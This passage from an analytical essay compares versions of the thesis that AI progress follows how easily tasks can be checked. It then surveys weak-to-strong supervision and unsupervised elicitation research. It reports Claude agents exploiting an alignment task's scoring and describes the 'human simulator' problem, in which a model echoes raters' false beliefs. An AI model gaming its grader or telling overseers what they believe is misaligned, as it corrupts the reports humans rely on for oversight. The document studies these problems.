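| Models failed the car-wash question, which is easy to check | Conflicts | Conflicts, unless only tasks that developers train on count | Fits | Conflicts, with the same exception |
| Imitators can outperform everyone they imitate | Allows | Depends on where "beyond" begins | Allows | Allows |
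| AI out-persuaded expert debaters | Unclear | Unclear | Allows | Unclear |

Some other cases fit all four versions, so they don't help us choose between them. For example, rewards succeeded in mathematics, Google's word-overlap reward failed to improve translations, and human ratings improved summaries only up to a point.

The unrestricted thesis does worst, and counting every predicted token as a check would only leave it unable to rank tasks.

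The reliability thesis explains advice well, but grammar is a problem for it. The thesis attributes reliability to training against a check, and pretraining did not involve checking sentences the model had written. A defender could reply that a grammar checker might have graded such sentences, but the thesis depends on checks that were used in training.

According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy's recent view is that AI can eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly determines the order. This is compatible with the reliability thesis, though it sounds like the opposite, if he means the order in which AI becomes reliable enough for people to hand over each task. For example, a model could translate contracts years before a law firm would let it do so without a translator checking its work.

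The signal thesis conflicts with none of the cases, which is partly a weakness. Once a model has learned a skill, it is easy to say that the signal must have been accurate and easy to obtain. To test the thesis fairly, researchers would have to rate the signal in advance, for example by counting the available demonstrations and asking experts to grade a sample. The thesis would then predict poor results wherever text is plentiful but few of its writers do the task well, as with diet advice.

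### Is the restriction a rescue?

A critic could say that defenders restricted the thesis to protect a failed prediction. In the critic's account, models learned to translate and write, which are hard skills to check, and defenders then claimed that the thesis had never applied to such skills.

The charge does not fit Karpathy, who allowed for imitation in his original statement. His claim that imitation is a "weaker" means could still be wrong, however. In the full text, reposted by MarketNews, he listed creative work among the tasks that lag behind. But in experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, imitation improved small models' creative writing more than rewards did. Whether imitation is the weaker means seems to depend on the task.

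The charge fits Wei better, because he words his law as a claim about training AI in general. He argues for it by observing that people can optimize virtually anything they can measure, and that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create a reinforcement learning environment. Since these premises are about learning from rewards, restricting the law to that kind of training brings it into line with his argument.

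Wei's main example, AlphaEvolve's search for a better answer to one unsolved problem, also lies beyond human demonstrations. He contrasts it with traditional machine learning, in which the training answers are known and the model is tested on new problems. It doesn't matter if AlphaEvolve "overfits" to its problem, because the only goal is a better answer to that problem.

A restriction is also less suspicious if it leads to predictions that could fail. The restricted thesis implies that progress in a well-documented but hard-to-check skill should slow near the level of the best human work, while progress in easily checked skills continues. Introducing a good check should then restart progress, but adding more demonstrations of the same quality should not. The experiments with poems and stories can't test these predictions, because the small models in them still lost most comparisons with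 human writing.

### Where do demonstrations end?

The restricted thesis needs a boundary between what demonstrations show and what lies beyond them. Imitation alone can take a model past the ability of the best person whose work it imitated, so that person's ability is a poor choice of boundary.

Whether a model has gone beyond its demonstrations also depends on whether we judge it by the sentence or by the page. Suppose that many translators each get 90 per cent of sentences right, with mistakes in different places. Each has only a 12 per cent chance of getting a whole 20-sentence page right. A model that follows the majority and gets 99 per cent of sentences right has an 82 per cent chance. Most of the translators have shown how to translate each sentence, so the model has gone beyond its demonstrations only in how often it gets a whole page right.

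Abreu and colleagues offer a formal boundary by defining skill generalization in terms of test questions that never occur in the training text. They could apply this definition to their invented world because they had decided which facts each writer knew and wrote about, but nobody has such a list for the web. Taken literally, the definition would also cover nearly everything people ask a chat assistant, since few requests exactly repeat something already written. Applying it more narrowly requires someone to decide which differences from the training text matter.

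A more practical approach is to look at the model instead of the text. Li and Liu's proposal for post-training suggests training a model by imitation, letting it make a realistic number of attempts, and treating whatever it never produces as beyond its demonstrations. This risks making the restricted thesis empty, because it is close to a truism that checking matters for whatever imitation didn't teach. But the thesis would still predict that, among the tasks such a model fails, further training should improve the easily checked ones faster.

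The boundary of human demonstrations is therefore gradual. A model that spells better than anyone who wrote its training text has barely gone beyond the demonstrations. One that combines facts from two demonstrations has gone further, and one that establishes a fact nobody knew has clearly gone beyond them. The restricted thesis is most useful for cases like this last one.

### Is there a ceiling on imitation?

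David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they say that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics.

Silver and Sutton argue that existing text can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people understand. They add that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that models can extract from human data is approaching a limit. A model that imitates people also inherits their ways of thinking. In Silver and Sutton's example, a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newton's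 mechanics. People moved past both ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world.

Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings also limit what a model can learn. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice judges it before anyone has followed it, so the assistant can't discover a better strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They would instead base rewards on consequences, such as a user's sleep and resting heart rate, or a student's exam results. People can still supply such rewards, for instance by eating a cake and reporting whether it was good, but not by judging only the recipe.

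Their leading example is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more while a program checked its work. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Critics of the idea that imitation limits a model to human ability question what the model is imitating. Abreu and colleagues point out that a language model is "not even trained to mimic a person". It learns from a whole group, and can outdo each member by pooling their votes or combining what they know. Yudkowsky's argument about prediction also implies that the task itself doesn't limit a model to human ability.

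These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Abreu and colleagues compare a model with individual people, while Silver and Sutton are concerned with what humanity as a whole does not yet know. Voting and combining could have made a model trained on the physics of 300 years ago better than any physicist of the time, but could not have given it quantum mechanics, which depends on measurements that nobody had made.

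In mathematics, by contrast, a new theorem follows from axioms already in the text, so a good enough predictor might reach it without any new observation. Christiano's objection still applies, though, because training on a hard task doesn't guarantee success at it. The case for a ceiling is therefore strongest for facts that someone has to observe, such as whether a diet works.

Silver and Sutton's proposal does not make such facts easy to learn. By Wei's criteria, a reward based on months of sleep and heart-rate data is slow and noisy. A reward can also track the wrong consequence, such as charitable donations when the aim is honest persuasion. Silver and Sutton suggest combining several measurements according to the user's goal and adjusting the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. This would help with obvious mistakes, but users can be satisfied with bad advice.

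Even if imitation has a ceiling, learning from experience may still need imitation as a starting point. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) records Karpathy's reply to Sutton, who had compared AI unfavourably with animals that learn by interacting with the world. Karpathy said that animals start with brains already shaped by evolution, while models have no such history and learn from human text instead. AlphaProof, with its 100,000 human proofs, fits his point.

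### What this means for forecasting

A forecaster needs to consider both how easily people can check a task and how many human demonstrations of it are available. The table combines these two factors, and its entries are rough expectations.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | Competition mathematics, routine programming: competent early, then better than most people | Prose, translation between major languages, business strategy: plausible early, then slower progress that is hard to measure |
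| Poorly documented | Puzzles with new rules, packing hexagons: a late start, then fast progress once a model sometimes succeeds | Translation into Tlingit, calming a frightened patient: late to appear and slow to improve |

People have written a great many business strategy documents, so a model should soon be able to produce one that reads like a consultant's. The unrestricted thesis instead predicts that AI will be bad at strategy, because strategies are hard to check. As with other kinds of advice, a strategy that reads well might not work.

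Forecasters also have to consider whether anyone will train a model for the task. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* notes that a company can build a checkable environment for its own field and train a model there, even if the large laboratories ignore that field. A task in the bottom left of the table can therefore be solved suddenly.

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that developers had already used, or would soon use, most of the high-quality sources of human data that could improve a strong model. They also said that progress from human data was slowing, but gave no figures for either claim. A shortage of human text would affect some skills more than others. A model that has learned from millions of pages of French probably gains little from another thousand, but a thousand good pages of Tlingit, if they existed, could greatly improve its Tlingit.

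Developers can pay people to write new demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but this costs more than using web text that people had already written for other reasons. Specialists' time is expensive, so the more a skill depends on commissioned examples, the less advantage imitation has over building a grader.

Some skills leave little text behind. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may record the temperature and blood pressure but not the change in the patient's face. A published book doesn't show its editor's best cuts. Negotiators write books of advice but seldom publish transcripts of their negotiations. A model that has learned from these books may explain negotiation well but do it badly, so a forecaster should count demonstrations of a skill rather than mentions of it.

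This could change if employers start recording more of the work. A call centre that records its conversations and whether each customer's problem was solved could use the conversations as demonstrations to imitate and the outcomes as a grader.

### What this means for supervision

When a model learns a skill by imitation, its work usually stays close to the range of what people produce, so people who know the task can judge it. A bilingual reader, for example, can find mistakes in a machine translation just as they can in a human one. Checking takes time, and readers may overlook a missing qualification or a confident falsehood, but people have the knowledge needed to catch such mistakes.

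Supervision gets harder when training takes a model beyond what humans have demonstrated. If a result can be checked reliably, as a formally verified proof can, people can accept it without understanding how the model found it. Otherwise, developers have to rely on ratings from people who may not understand the work.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Tests might show that the program runs, but people would also need to know whether it does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Most demonstrations and ratings would come from people less capable than the model.

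### Weak-to-strong supervision

Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, studied this problem by letting a small model take the place of the human supervisor. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger base model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This score is the ceiling.

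They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table shows the results of training on the weak labels alone, and the method that helped most with each kind of task.

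| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
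| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | First training the student to imitate the replies |

When the smallest model supervised the largest on the language questions, rewarding confidence raised the recovered share of the performance gap from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. But the students did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to judging prose or advice. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

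They explain the gains by saying that the supervisor only has to indicate which parts of the student's existing knowledge to use. Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and often misreads sarcasm. For a student that learned about sarcasm in pretraining, "positive or negative" may be a simpler explanation of the labels than "positive or negative, except when sarcastic".

Several results support this explanation. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy those mistakes. For preferences, the share of the gap recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to imitate all the replies in the data, good and bad, without indicating which ones people had preferred. This extra imitation apparently made the relevant knowledge easier to draw out.

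The effect does not last if training continues too long. When the gap between the two models was large, the student often improved at first, then got worse before finishing its first pass through the examples, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Its bounds depend on how good the supervisor is, and it warns against training the student too long on the weak labels.

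Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining more directly. They took 154 copies of one model and 317 of another, saved at different points in pretraining, and trained each on labels from a model with about a seventh as many parameters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest copies did not outperform the smaller model. Later copies did, before the results levelled off.

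This is good evidence that the student's extra ability comes from pretraining. Yao and colleagues also report that success depended closely on how easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity. This is less surprising given that their students were themselves linear classifiers attached to an unchanged model.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the method as drawing out latent knowledge. If so, the method can help people use abilities that a model has acquired by imitation, but it can't create ones the model lacks. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students in earlier work still fell short of models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels were especially harmful when the test examples differed from the training examples.

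### When the supervision problem becomes easy to check

Researchers can measure the gap recovered because they have the correct answers and hide them from the student. This makes weak-to-strong research itself easy to check, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave the task to AI agents.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap. Claude agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and recovered 97 per cent. The work cost about $18,000.

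The verifiability thesis would predict both the result and its problems. Anthropic reported that the agents had exploited the scoring in ways the researchers did not expect, and concluded that automated research is practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded. It now considers designing good evaluations the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production. A high score on hidden answers therefore doesn't show that a method will work on the problems it is meant for, where nobody has the answers.

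### Drawing out knowledge without a supervisor

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a supervisor altogether. Their method gives a base model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. It scores a set of labels by

score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. When the model is given the label "true" for the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying, it assigns a higher probability to "true" for the claim that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labelling both claims true therefore scores better than labelling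 one true and the other false.

The search started with a few random labels, often eight, then added or changed one at a time. The researchers trained the model on the finished labels. It was right on 90.9 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions, compared with 92.0 per cent after training on the correct labels. It scored 68.0 per cent at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5 per cent after training on labels from people.

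The method also worked on a task that models do better than people. Given two blog posts, the model had to choose which was more likely written by a man. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80 per cent of the time, almost the same as when it was trained on correct labels. Training it on the annotators' labels would have made it less accurate.

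Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Their assistant did about as well overall as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Another reward model, not people, scored both assistants, so this is weak evidence about what users would prefer.

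*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that a model's self-improvement is unsupervised only if one ignores pretraining. Pretraining on human text determines which labels are coherent under the model, so human demonstrations still supply the information.

That dependence also limits the method. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

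A model may also find a different concept from the one people want. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on harder data. Asked to judge whether political statements were true, most methods instead sorted them into left-wing and right-wing. On mathematics problems, the methods became less accurate when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions. No method was reliable in all the tests. The researchers replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a substitute that takes less compute, so the results don't measure that method directly, but they suggest that its earlier successes came on unusually favourable data.

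### What imitation does not guarantee

These methods are used to find what a model has learned about the truth, but its output may still differ from that. Burns and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is reporting what is true, from honesty, which is reporting what one believes. Imitation guarantees neither, because human text contains sales pitches, excuses and lies as well as sincere explanations, and a model that predicts it well must be able to produce all of them.

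Training on human ratings can make this worse. Suppose a model has learned the correct information about a medicine from medical journals, but its raters share a false belief about it. The model gets a higher rating if it repeats their belief. Enough such cases could train it to say what its raters would say instead of what it has learned. Burns and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Christiano, call this the "human simulator" problem.

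They also explain why their experiments may understate it. The students had never learned to predict what a small language model would say, so their supervisors' mistakes were unfamiliar and hard to copy. But pretraining consists largely of learning to predict what people will say, so a future model supervised by people might easily reproduce their judgements exactly, including their errors.

Their experiments were also favourable because people had probably discussed many of the test questions online, so the students had indirectly learned the answers from human text. A model can't learn something by imitation if no person knows it. It might learn it through reinforcement learning instead, and Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to draw out. They report one encouraging result from computer vision, where a student that had learned from unlabelled images still did much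 better than its weak supervisor. But people can check at a glance whether a model has correctly recognized an object in a photograph.
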